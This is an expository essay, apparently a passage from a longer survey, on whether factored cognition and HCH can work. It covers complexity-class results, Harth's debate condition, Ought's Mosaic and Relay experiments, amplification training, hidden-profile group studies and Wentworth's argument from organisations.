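The first expression gives λy.y to a function that returns its input, so the answer is λy.y. The second uses a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the answer is λw.w. Elkins worked out both answers one step at a time, following the rules of the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating such expressions. After these two examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help, including one that raises numbers to a power and others that never finish. Elkins read the stored actions as code to check that Affable had learned the right behavior.

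Two examples were presumably enough because the procedure has only a few rules, and a long expression needs the same rules as a short one, only more often. The demonstration shows that a finite amount of human work can start a computation of any length, but Elkins already knew the procedure.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked which problems such schemes could solve in principle. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the human can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and nothing harder. The second is that the human can consult an arbitrarily powerful model during training. A scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human could follow some strategy such that any model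 trained to perfection on that strategy would answer correctly. The human may be unable to check the answer, and would have to trust it because the model is known to be optimal.

Hubinger first proved that the basic version of HCH, which he called weak HCH, reaches PSPACE. He raised this to EXP in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The updated results include the following:

| Class | Problems in the class | Scheme |
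|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in a number of steps limited by a power of the input's length | A model that imitates one person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with an amount of memory limited in the same way | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponentially many steps | Weak HCH |
| NEXP | Solutions can be checked in exponentially many steps | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Strong HCH |

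All of these are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to do more.

The proof for weak HCH shows how people can carry out a computation that is far too large for any of them to read. It uses a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, moving one cell at a time. After 2^300 steps, the tape could be too long for anyone to copy, so people ask only about small parts of the computation. The root asks what state the computer is in at the final step, and the person who receives this question asks about the state and a few nearby symbols one step earlier. Others ask what symbol was a certain number of cells from the computer's position at an earlier step. Each question needs only two or three answers about the step before, and the questions end at the blank tape. The messages stay short because a step number as large as 2^300 has only 91 digits.

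However, the tree has as many levels as the computation has steps, so nobody could run it. Strong HCH is not even limited to exponential time, because people can pass pointers to the two halves of the tape and update only the current cell.

One commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, a type of puzzle that becomes extremely hard as it grows, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Another commenter argued that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, so an argument about perfectly trained models may not show whether the models people actually build are safe. One reply was that proofs about the ideal case are still a useful check, just as an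 engineer has more confidence in an algorithm that provably works under ideal conditions.

That reply seems reasonable if the results are only meant to rule out one kind of failure. If HCH couldn't solve hard problems even with ideal workers, there would be little reason to study it with real ones. But proving that some strategy exists is a weak guarantee, because every strategy in the proofs starts from a known program for the problem, and no one has a program that determines whether a novel's narrator is lying.

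### A good split may exist without anyone finding it

Rafael Harth developed a formal account of this gap. For a given person, let *d*(*s*) be how difficult it is for her to verify the statement *s*, where 1 is the most difficulty she can manage. An explanation of *s* is a list of statements plus a final statement that the others together imply *s*. Because the inference is itself a statement, anyone who rejects *s* must also reject something in the explanation. In Ought's example of the film banned in China, all four subclaims could have been true, and the false statement was that together they implied the claim.

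An argument tree starts with an answer, explains it, explains some of the statements in that explanation, and so on. The leaves are the statements at which the explaining stops. A tree is as difficult as its hardest leaf. Harth's condition for a question *q* with correct answer *a* is

min over trees *T* for *a* of (max over leaves *s* of *T* of *d*(*s*)) ≤ 1.

The correct answer must have at least one tree in which the judge can verify every leaf. Harth wrote this condition for an ideal debate between two maximally powerful debaters. The first chooses the tree, the second picks a route to the leaf that the judge will find hardest, and the judge checks only that leaf. He proved that an honest debater can win in this setting exactly when the answer can be built up in layers from statements the judge can verify directly.

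The condition doesn't limit the size of the tree. A debater needs only a few leaves to show that pages 12, 90 and 250 can't all be true. She may need 44,850 leaves, one for each pair of pages, to show that no two pages in the novel contradict each other, but the condition still holds because the judge can verify each leaf.

Harth also stressed that judging a statement can require context beyond its words. Nobody can judge "Now *y* = *a* × *b*" without knowing what the letters stand for, and "The narrator is lying on page 40" also needs context. A better tree might use one leaf for what he says on page 40, another for a neighbour's report on page 212 that she saw him at the station that evening, and a third for the absence of any reason to doubt the neighbour. The first two leaves are easy to judge, but judging the third may require most of the book. Whether someone can explain it in turn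 through easier statements depends on the novel.

Harth found no comparable condition for HCH, and could only state the hypothesis as the claim that HCH correctly answers every question in some set. A person in HCH has to choose a split in order to find the answer, whereas a debater already knows the answer and chooses the split that makes it easiest to check.

Harth's example is the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Someone who knows the proof would ask whether, given any finite list of primes, she can construct a prime that isn't on it. She can, by multiplying the listed primes, adding 1, and taking any prime factor of the result. The steps are easy to check, but a person who had never seen the proof might not think to ask that question. Harth also imagined a person who can look at 100 possible explanations chosen at random from a million. If only one of the million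 is simple enough for her, her chance of finding it is 1 in 10,000.

In a large tree, different copies could try different candidate subquestions. If each person asks two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels has about 10^30 people. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible texts of 20 characters, so the copies could try them all. But there are about 10^286 possible texts of 200 characters, and useful subquestions are often that long. Blind search is hopeless for most questions, so the copies would need good guesses about where to look. For example, a reader who suspects the narrator could ask for every passage in which someone else describes the same evening, which cuts the search down to a few pages.

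### Nearly decomposable problems

Good splits may be common. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to affect one another. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour can therefore ignore the other rooms, and to predict it over several days she needs only the average temperature of each of the other rooms.

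Simon also explained why such systems should be common. A watchmaker who assembles a thousand parts in one go loses all her work whenever someone interrupts her, but one who builds stable units of ten parts loses very little. Systems that evolve or that people build gradually should therefore tend to consist of stable units.

If a novel is nearly decomposable, a tree can work through it with far fewer comparisons. Suppose the novel has 30 chapters of ten pages. Comparing every pair of pages within each chapter takes 1,350 comparisons, and comparing every pair of chapter summaries takes 435 more. The total is 1,785, about 1/25 of the 44,850 needed to compare every pair of pages in the novel. The chapter summaries play the same role as the average room temperatures.

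The saving depends on whether the summaries include the relevant details. About 97% of page pairs are in different chapters, and these may well be the pairs most likely to conflict, because an author usually remembers what she wrote a few pages ago. If page 12 mentions Anna's birthday in passing, the chapter summary will probably leave it out. In a story with an unreliable narrator, the author may have deliberately hidden the connection between distant chapters in details that a summary would omit.

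How often real problems resemble Simon's building is an empirical question. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most real problems do not factor, and other researchers have tried to measure how much chunks of a text depend on one another. Simon noted that people may find nearly decomposable systems everywhere partly because these are the systems they can understand. The same bias could affect experiments on factored cognition, since researchers will more easily think of test questions they already know how to split.

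## How much extra work does splitting a task create?

Suppose every node in a tree asks five subquestions, down to a bottom row six levels below the root. The tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 nodes. If each person works for 15 minutes, that comes to about 4,900 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A seventh level would raise the total to about 24,400 hours. In general, a tree with *b* subquestions per node and *d* levels below the root has

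N = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

nodes.

In the tree with 19,531 nodes, 80% of the people are in the bottom row and answer questions directly. The other 20%, or 3,906 people, split questions and combine answers. Giving everyone a simpler job increases the share of people who split and combine. If each question were split into only two subquestions, the tree would need 14 levels below the root to have at least as many people in the bottom row. It would then have 32,767 nodes, and people would spend half of the 8,200 total hours splitting and combining.

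If everyone asks all five subquestions at once and enough workers are free, the root could have an answer in an hour and 45 minutes. If everyone instead waits for each answer before choosing the next question, only one person works at a time, and the same tree takes about 200 days of round-the-clock work.

The extra work is the difference between the hours people in the tree spend on a question and the hours one person would spend on it. A total of 4,900 hours isn't necessarily wasteful, because some questions are worth that much work.

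### Where the extra hours go

One person reading the 300-page flood-barrier report at two minutes a page would take ten hours to find out whether anything in it casts doubt on the flood records. In a tree, 300 people each read one page. Each also spends a minute reading the question and a minute writing an answer, so the bottom row takes 20 hours of work. Thirty people then combine ten answers each, three people combine ten results each, and the root combines the last three. At five minutes per person, combining adds almost three hours, for a total of about 23.

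Doubling the work, or slightly more, would be a modest increase, but follow-up questions add much more. Suppose the readers find the note about the faulty river gauge, and the root now wants to know which calculations relied on it. The woman who read the whole report can probably remember roughly where to look. No one in the tree can do that, so unless someone kept an index, 300 new people have to read the pages again. Ten such questions take the tree about 230 hours, while the single reader needs her original ten hours plus a little time for each question. Storing old answers helps when a question is repeated, but these ten are all different.

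Reading in can be even more expensive when people continue each other's work. Suppose each turn lasts *t* minutes, of which the worker spends *r* reading what others have done and *w* writing notes for the next person. A job that needs *W* minutes of actual progress then takes

*W* / (*t* − *r* − *w*)

turns. Take a job of 60 minutes, turns of ten minutes, and two minutes for writing notes. If reading in takes five minutes, the job needs 20 turns, or 200 minutes of work. If it takes seven, the job needs 60 turns, or ten hours. If it takes eight, nobody makes any progress, and adding more people doesn't help. The notes also tend to get longer as the work goes on, so a group can start well and still reach this point.

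Finally, somebody has to decide who works on what and when, so that two people don't answer the same subquestion by accident and nobody tries to combine answers that haven't arrived. Ought had trouble with this as soon as it ran trees with several people, although in theory the coordination takes no time.

### Mosaic

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, its web application for trees of questions. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In total, they spent about 50 person-hours in the sessions, including some time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds per node.

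Ought had expected a human manager to hand out the pieces, but this was harder than it had thought, so it wrote a scheduler instead. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same node, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure people finished subquestions before anyone returned to the question above. Participants also had to work out how to cooperate, such as whether someone with time left over should keep working or give the time back for use elsewhere in the tree. They proposed rules for such cases but did not yet follow them consistently.

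SAT questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took "at least 1-2 hours" with Mosaic. Ought did not say whether it meant hours on the clock or hours of work summed over the participants. If it meant hours of work, splitting multiplied the work by about 12. If it meant hours on the clock, the factor would be nearly 100 if eight people spent all of that time on a single question, but the true figure would be lower because the group worked on several questions at once (five in the second session). Ought said it solved only a few of the questions because sessions were limited to an hour. That suggests hours on the clock, but it is also consistent with hours of work, because an hour with eight people, some of it spent on discussion, would be too short for five questions that each needed one or two hours of work.

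Some of this extra work came from the time limit. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 375 words in 90 seconds, with no time left to think or write. Ought found that the limit did force people to split the work, but that the "frantic action" it caused might make the problem harder than necessary. It came to prefer a bandwidth limit, for example 400 characters in and 400 characters out. Under that limit, a person can think for as long as she likes but sees only a fragment of the passage. The drawback is that she may again do much of her reasoning in her head.

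Ought also introduced oracles, participants with full background information and no limit on their budget. An oracle answers a subquestion directly, so no one has to work through the subtree below it. Ought used oracles for the subquestions that would give the least evidence about whether splitting works, such as those that people could clearly answer by splitting them further. If oracles answer four of every five subquestions in the tree with 19,531 nodes, and ordinary participants handle the fifth, only 7 ordinary nodes and 24 oracle answers remain. Even if each oracle answer takes 15 minutes, the work takes less than eight hours in total.

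This weakens the experiment's evidence. Someone has to judge in advance which subtrees are easy, and that judgement is part of what the experiment was meant to test. An oracle also knows the whole passage, so her answer may include a detail that a person who saw only a fragment would have left out.

Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty. This seems a fair reading of 50 hours of exploratory work, although a method that takes hours to answer a ten-minute question is also very hard to test on anything more interesting. Ought (2019) reported moving that year from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation, and one of its later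 trees ran for two months.

### Relay

Between September and November 2018, Ought also tried a looser arrangement called Relay, built and run by Ben Goldhaber, which had no tree. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next, who had not seen any of the work before their turn. This continued until someone found the answer. Players could see everything that earlier players had written, so only the time limit kept them from understanding the whole task.

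The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, so it was clear who had succeeded. Ought estimated that the problems it chose would take one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

In total, 103 programmers took part. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours, and solved four.

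At 20 to 90 minutes each, one person could solve between 32 and 144 such problems in 48 hours. That comparison is unfair to Relay because the 48 hours average only 72 minutes per problem, and Ought counted just 25 problems with at least five attempts. Many of the others received less time than a good programmer might have needed alone. Some of the unsolved problems were also nearly solved. On one of them, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

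The longest chain had 41 players, who together could have spent almost seven hours on their problem. The problem was about numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The players' program kept a checklist of the digits it had found in each number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. For example, a program with this mistake would reject 9876543210, which meets both conditions, because it would leave the 9 unticked. The players made substantial progress on the rest, but the faulty line was still there when the last of them finished.

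To find this line, a player would have had to know what the checklist was for, which meant understanding both the problem and a program that dozens of strangers had edited. Ten minutes was barely enough to read both. A test on one number with a known answer might have exposed the mistake much sooner, and Ought later listed writing such tests among the strategies that seemed to help. But writing a test uses up most of a turn and doesn't advance the solution.

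One participant later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, so *r* alone used up *t*, leaving no time to restate them more simply for the next player. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and anyone who could program could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

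Players found ways to reduce the reading. They crossed out dead ends, put labels in square brackets so that others knew what to skip, and spent some turns only tidying the notes. Ought observed that a group does well when its members make small contributions and improve the next player's position, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. People usually needed several attempts to learn this, and most of the 103 players worked on only a few problems.

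Ought therefore concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of solving these puzzles. It said "probably" because it had not rigorously compared Relay with people working alone. Some players also lacked the skill to solve the problems alone, so a failure might have had nothing to do with the ten-minute turns. HCH would not have this difficulty, because every node is the same person. A tree would also spare most people the ten-page document, but only if someone higher up could turn the problem into jobs like the check for primes.

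### Does the tree have to be efficient?

The main reply to these numbers is that the hours don't matter, because nobody intends to run the tree. HCH is an ideal that a trained model is supposed to approximate. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) wrote explicitly that a "better" policy need not use less computation or time. He expected the process that improves on a person or model to use a huge amount of both, and thought the problem was easier partly because that process is allowed to be extremely inefficient.

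*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this into an argument about iterated distillation and amplification. Call the model in training X. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, X can improve by learning from their answers. The copies can also work one after another, so it doesn't matter if the task is hard to do in parallel. A company that hired ten people for a 10% gain would go bankrupt, but X needs the extra copies only during training.

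The extra work also arises for only one level at a time, because X answers a person's subquestions directly. With five subquestions, a single round of training takes six pieces of work, compared with 19,531 for the full tree. The difference is even larger if every node sends each of its five subquestions to three different copies to protect against mistakes. The full tree then grows to 12.2 million nodes, or about three million hours, while a single round of training grows to 16 pieces of work.

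Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one of them, X receives a list that assigns each of 64 items a successor and has to say which item it reaches from a given starting point after, for example, 32 steps. X can split this by asking where the first 16 steps lead, and then where 16 more steps lead from there. If people kept splitting every subquestion down to single steps, they would have to split 31 questions and still look up 32 steps, so splitting would save no work over following the list from the start. None of the five ways of splitting was efficient to run directly.

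Splitting tasks worked well as a way to train a model. At first the model answered at random, so only questions that needed no help from it got useful answers. The model learned those answers, which made slightly harder questions answerable, and so on up to the full task. Each task required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that shows how to split a question and combine the results, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Training by splitting took somewhat more steps than ordinary training and about twice as much computation per question.

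The trained model, X, also avoids rereading. In these experiments, it processed the whole list or graph once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. Christiano and colleagues expected that such a model might solve a task completely differently from the person who taught it, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They thought this flexibility mattered because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving them together.

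Training one level at a time answers the objection that a tree would take too many hours, but it is a less convincing answer to what happened in Mosaic and Relay.

People still have to supply the examples. At 15 minutes each, 24,000 of them would take 6,000 hours, more than the whole tree of 19,531 nodes. They can be worth the time because they teach a model to handle many questions at many depths, whereas the tree answers only one question. But Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples than their artificial tasks did. In their experiments, a short program written in advance split the tasks instead of a person. They said the results therefore give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

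The examples also have to be correct at every level. In the artificial tasks, a request for a single fact, such as the successor of one item, immediately returned the true answer, and the higher-level answers all depended on these facts. In the flood-barrier report, somebody has to read page 41 and answer a question about it, and a person who doesn't know about the faulty gauge will get it wrong. X will then learn the wrong answer, however much computing time is available.

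At higher levels, the correct answers have to come from the previous round of training. A group can answer a question at one level only if X already answers several questions correctly at the level below, and X was always somewhat less accurate than the group it learned from. Even a small loss matters when the gain is also small. If each round made X 10% better and training lost nothing, 25 rounds would make it almost 11 times as good. If training lost a tenth of what the group had achieved, each round would leave X slightly worse than before (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). So the claim that help of any size is enough holds only if the gain exceeds the loss in training.

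X's training set must also include every kind of subquestion that people will ask, as well as the questions they care about. Christiano and colleagues could work out the subquestions in advance for the artificial tasks. Nobody can list the subquestions that a judgement about a flood barrier might need, so the designers would have to collect them as people ask them, and these may change as X improves.

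The most serious limit of the reply is that it applies to slow work but not to work that makes no progress. *Capability amplification* points out that if no arrangement of copies of a person can do a task together, then no amplification procedure can train a model to do it either. If a group takes two hours to answer a ten-minute question, a model can still learn to give the answer quickly, but if every worker spends the whole turn reading the notes, the group produces no answer for the model to learn from. The Mosaic results look like slow work, since Ought believed its participants would succeed with more time. The chain of 41 is harder to classify. Perhaps one player in a hundred would have noticed the faulty line, in which case a longer chain would probably have found it. Or perhaps nobody could have found it in ten minutes, and a thousand more players would not have helped.

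An experimenter can use oracles to tell these cases apart without running a full tree. She gives one person correct answers to all his subquestions, checks whether he reaches the right conclusion, and repeats this for each level. This is close to what happens in one round of training, with the oracle in place of a well-trained X. If people fail even with correct answers to their subquestions, the problem isn't the number of hours. If they succeed, the experimenter still needs a source of correct answers for X to learn from. Someone who has read the passage can provide them for an SAT question, but nobody can for the questions that motivate HCH. For those questions, the answers at each level can only be as good as the ones X learned to give at the level below.

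## Do human groups and organisations show that it cannot work?

People in a meeting can question one another about what each of them knows, which nodes in the basic version of HCH can't do. Even so, they often fail to put their facts together. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrated the problem with three people, X, Y and Z, who must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all of them are equally convincing. Each person knows every fact in favour of B but only three of the seven in favour of A:

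| Person | Facts in favour of A | Facts in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |

All three prefer B, by four facts to three, but A wins by seven to four once they pool their facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone with everybody's facts can see which option is best. The three would vote unanimously for B. B would also win if they added up their counts, by twelve to nine, because all three count the same four facts for B. To discover that A is better, they have to tell one another which facts they have.

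Stasser and Titus tested this with 228 psychology students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. In some groups, everyone read the complete profiles. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones. Many of these students also read all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones.

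When everyone had read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. When the information was split among the four members, only 18% did, though together they still had all of it. Discussion didn't correct the first impressions. In the groups whose members had all read a flattering account of B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The researchers had warned the students that others in the group might know things they didn't, but the warning alone was not enough to make them look for the missing facts.

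Stasser and Titus proposed that a discussion favours facts that support what people already prefer and facts that many people know. Widely known facts are favoured because more people might bring them up, and this can lead a group to the wrong choice even if everybody is fair-minded. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time, but a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). On average the group then hears 2.6 facts in favour of B and 2.5 in favour of A. If the chance were 50%, it would hear 3.5 for B and 3.9 for A.

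In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups facing one were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts they had in common, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

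Groups do better when they think there is an answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave students a murder mystery and told some groups that they had enough evidence to solve it. When the crucial clues were split among members, these groups were nearly twice as likely to name the right suspect as groups that believed the evidence was insufficient.

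A tree could avoid much of this by asking for facts instead of opinions. If the root asked X, Y and Z to list everything they knew about both options, she would receive 21 items, cross out the duplicates and see that A wins. Nobody in a tree has to defend a position in front of others, and the root can insist on complete lists. But if the facts came from 300 pages instead of three people, the lists would exceed the bandwidth limit and someone would have to summarise them. If each branch sent up only the judgement that B looks slightly better, the root would have the same problem as the students.

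The root also has to weigh the facts properly once she has them. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, drew on more than 25 years of this research and concluded that it matters how thoroughly and how impartially people handle information, both in their own thinking and in discussion. HCH complicates this because the copies share everything Hugh believed before he started. If Hugh wrongly thinks that embankments are always cheaper than barriers, 300 copies may tell the root so, and she has to remember to count them as one opinion.

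### Crowds that never see the whole

In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Nathan Hahn and colleagues described a system that produces articles from the work of people who each see only part of the whole. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had no special expertise. They collected material from the web on questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain or which day trips to take from Barcelona. A program called Alloy used machine learning to sort this material into categories. The system then structured the article around these categories and assigned further jobs based on the results so far.

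The system wrote articles on 11 questions, and each article cost about $100. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*, a university news release (Spice, 2016), reports that paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results. The exception was travel, and the researchers thought this was because travel websites already put a lot of effort into their pages.

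This is probably the best evidence that people can write something coherent without anyone seeing the whole, but it has limits. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) reported that the reviewers were also Mechanical Turk workers, so the ratings show that the articles impressed ordinary readers, not necessarily that they were accurate. An article about drains also splits easily, because the advice on using a plunger doesn't depend on the advice about baking soda. And the computer kept track of the whole article, whereas no participant in HCH does this.

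Turkomatic, an earlier system, was closer to HCH because its workers decided how to split a task and could split the pieces again. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a page of study notes, the tasks succeeded when the person who requested the work watched the plan develop and corrected it. Without her input, workers had only a limited idea of what she wanted. Copies of her would know her tastes, which should help, but they would still have to learn from a short message what she wanted this time.

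Other projects have kept a few people who understand the whole. When the Japanese telecoms company NTT split up the programming of a web application, two dedicated engineers divided the work and combined the pieces, while developers with time to spare wrote and reviewed them. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks, with each expert handing work on to the next. These teams needed half the work time of self-managed teams.

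That success depended on having a suitable plan. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six teams that followed fixed plans to build web applications. The plans helped people coordinate but often stopped them from adapting when the work turned out differently than expected. Workers sometimes saw a better way to proceed but couldn't take it. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), such plans also encourage people to think about their own job instead of the final product, because designers write each step so that one person can finish it alone. People who had roles instead of steps could talk to one another and change course together.

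HCH is more flexible than a fixed plan, since each person chooses her next subquestion after reading the answer to the last one. But changes to the overall plan have to come from above. Suppose the person who checks the price of steel on page 212 of the flood-barrier report learns from a footnote that the city intends to divert the river. The barrier may now be pointless, but she can't call a meeting. She can only mention the footnote in her answer and hope that each person between her and the root, who asked about something else, will realise how much it matters.

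### Wentworth's argument from organisations

John Wentworth doubts that most real problems can be split into separate pieces, and he thinks ordinary working life has already settled the question against HCH. He argued this in a 2022 essay that he described as deliberately one-sided, a statement of his intuitions rather than his considered judgement. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and suggested that it seems plausible mainly to people who have never worked in a company with more than a dozen employees.

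One reply is that people in HCH all want to help, while real bureaucrats pursue their own interests. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help. In his view, large organisations work badly because they lack good interfaces, which are boundaries that let people on each side do their part while knowing little about the other side. An electrical socket is a good interface because a kettle manufacturer doesn't need to know how the power station works. Wentworth argued that people rarely find new interfaces for intellectual work, and that anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money.

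One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to get a much better one. He had seen the same thing at a technology startup, where a product designer who could program did far better than one who had to explain everything to an engineer. People have long had these problems, and they have strong financial reasons to solve them.

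The example fits AI well, because a person who asks a highly capable system for help is often in the owner's position. But Wentworth compares the pair with one person who has both kinds of knowledge. The pair will usually still write a better contract than the owner could alone. HCH is meant for questions where no one person has all the knowledge needed, and a tree that does worse on them than an ideal expert would might still be the best supervisor available.

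One commenter who had worked in engineering agreed that ten people can design a better device than any one of them. But in the commenter's experience, the ten must constantly explain things to one another, until each understands much of what the others are doing. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, or by realising that the customer never needed what the specification demanded. The commenter therefore expected the project to collapse if 100 people with a tenth of the time each replaced the ten. HCH divides work in the same way, but among far more people with far less time each.

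Other commenters thought the evidence from companies supported the opposite view. One observed that the value of companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and that nearly all those worth more than $100 million at sale or listing had over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets split work well, but claimed that people have no general ability to split problems, and that a plan for making AI safe would have to split a great many subproblems, any one of which could make the plan fail.

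Another commenter guessed from a handful of mostly programming projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people achieve ten times as much as one. If this rule held for the previous section's tree of 19,531 people, they would achieve about 140 times as much as one person does in 15 minutes, or roughly what one person does in 35 hours. Spending 4,900 hours of work to get that result would be impractical for a company, but the result would still be a gain for HCH. However, the rule comes from teams of at most 100 people, who had much longer than 15 minutes to learn what they were doing.

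### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai argued that Wentworth had applied his intuitions about firms to HCH without explaining why they should hold there. Economists who study why firms exist explain most inefficiencies by assuming that people have different interests. For example, a supplier may exaggerate her costs, so the buyer spends money checking them. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of these costs would vanish from the models, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. HCH also has unlimited free labour, so it can use as many coordinators as it needs. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he wanted to know why shared interests and free labour would not be enough.

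Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that copies of one AI model don't each have to be taught how to work together. If a company teaches 10,000 employees a procedure that takes ten hours to learn, the training takes 100,000 hours in total. With 10,000 copies of a model, the designers have to teach the procedure only once, so they could use a far more elaborate one. They could also draw on earlier work such as *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which analysed 107 papers to establish which ways of arranging small tasks serve which purposes. For example, designers can get more varied answers by giving several workers the same task.

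Wentworth accepted Shah's point about procedures, but said that if so much depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. Shah also argued that after 100 rounds of training with two subquestions each, the model approximates an organisation of 2^100 members, which could use strategies no real organisation can. Wentworth found this less convincing because, in his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect this to reverse at some enormous size.

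Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they imagined copies of themselves behaving differently. Shah imagined that a group of his copies would do much better than he would alone, provided they had time to practise. Wentworth imagined that his copies, if arranged in a tree, would politely refuse to take part. He thought they would do well if left to themselves, but that they would form small teams, write on forums and offer one another rewards for solving problems. He also suspected that most people believe an organisation made up of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of those who believe this are wrong.

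### Credit assignment

Wentworth's main answer to Wei Dai concerned credit assignment, the problem of working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, since people want credit and try to avoid blame. Wentworth argued that it is at least as much an information problem. Factory managers learn from prices which materials are scarce, and they would need to know this even if everyone in the economy shared one goal.

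A commenter supported him with two examples from his own life. Early in the covid pandemic, the people in his shared house spent hours each week negotiating what they could do, such as whether they could order takeaway food if they heated it in the oven first. They then replaced the rules with a price of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. To set the price, they multiplied the value each housemate put on their own life by the share of it they would lose on average from an infection, added up the results and divided by a million. A party with an estimated risk of 40 microcovids would cost $40, and nobody had to discuss whether it was allowed. The housemates trusted one another completely to report their risks, yet the price still saved them a lot of arguing.

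His other example was his team at work, whose members sometimes name a price when a colleague wants them to stay late for a meeting or move to another desk. Sometimes a colleague named a much higher price than he expected for a request that seemed clearly right to him, and he then learned of a drawback he had not known about. He thought the prices were useful mainly because neither side can easily see how much a request matters to the other, not because the two sides had different goals.

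Nodes in a tree with a limited budget would face the same difficulty. Suppose one copy wants 500 more calls to check the flood records and another wants 500 to check the construction costs. Both want the best possible verdict on the barrier, but neither knows how much the other would achieve with the calls, and the person above them knows less about each job than they do. Wei Dai replied that work that uses a lot of resources isn't necessarily a problem for HCH, because an unlimited tree could grant both requests. He added that the difficulty is worse among people with different goals, who have a reason to misstate their prices. Both points seem right, but the first applies only to the ideal version, because any tree that someone can run has a limited budget.

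Even with unlimited labour, the person above also has to decide which answers to believe. If one copy reports that the barrier is high enough and another reports that it isn't, she has to work out which one is wrong. She can ask more copies to investigate, but then she has to judge their reports too.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell from real organisations that credit assignment would still be hard without selfishness. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anybody tried to game the system, yet coordination problems were still common. This is one man's recollection, and he acknowledged knowing of no mathematical result showing that a group with shared goals would end up using prices internally. His account does fit the hidden-profile experiments, where the students had little to gain by choosing the wrong president.

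### Which failures would remain?

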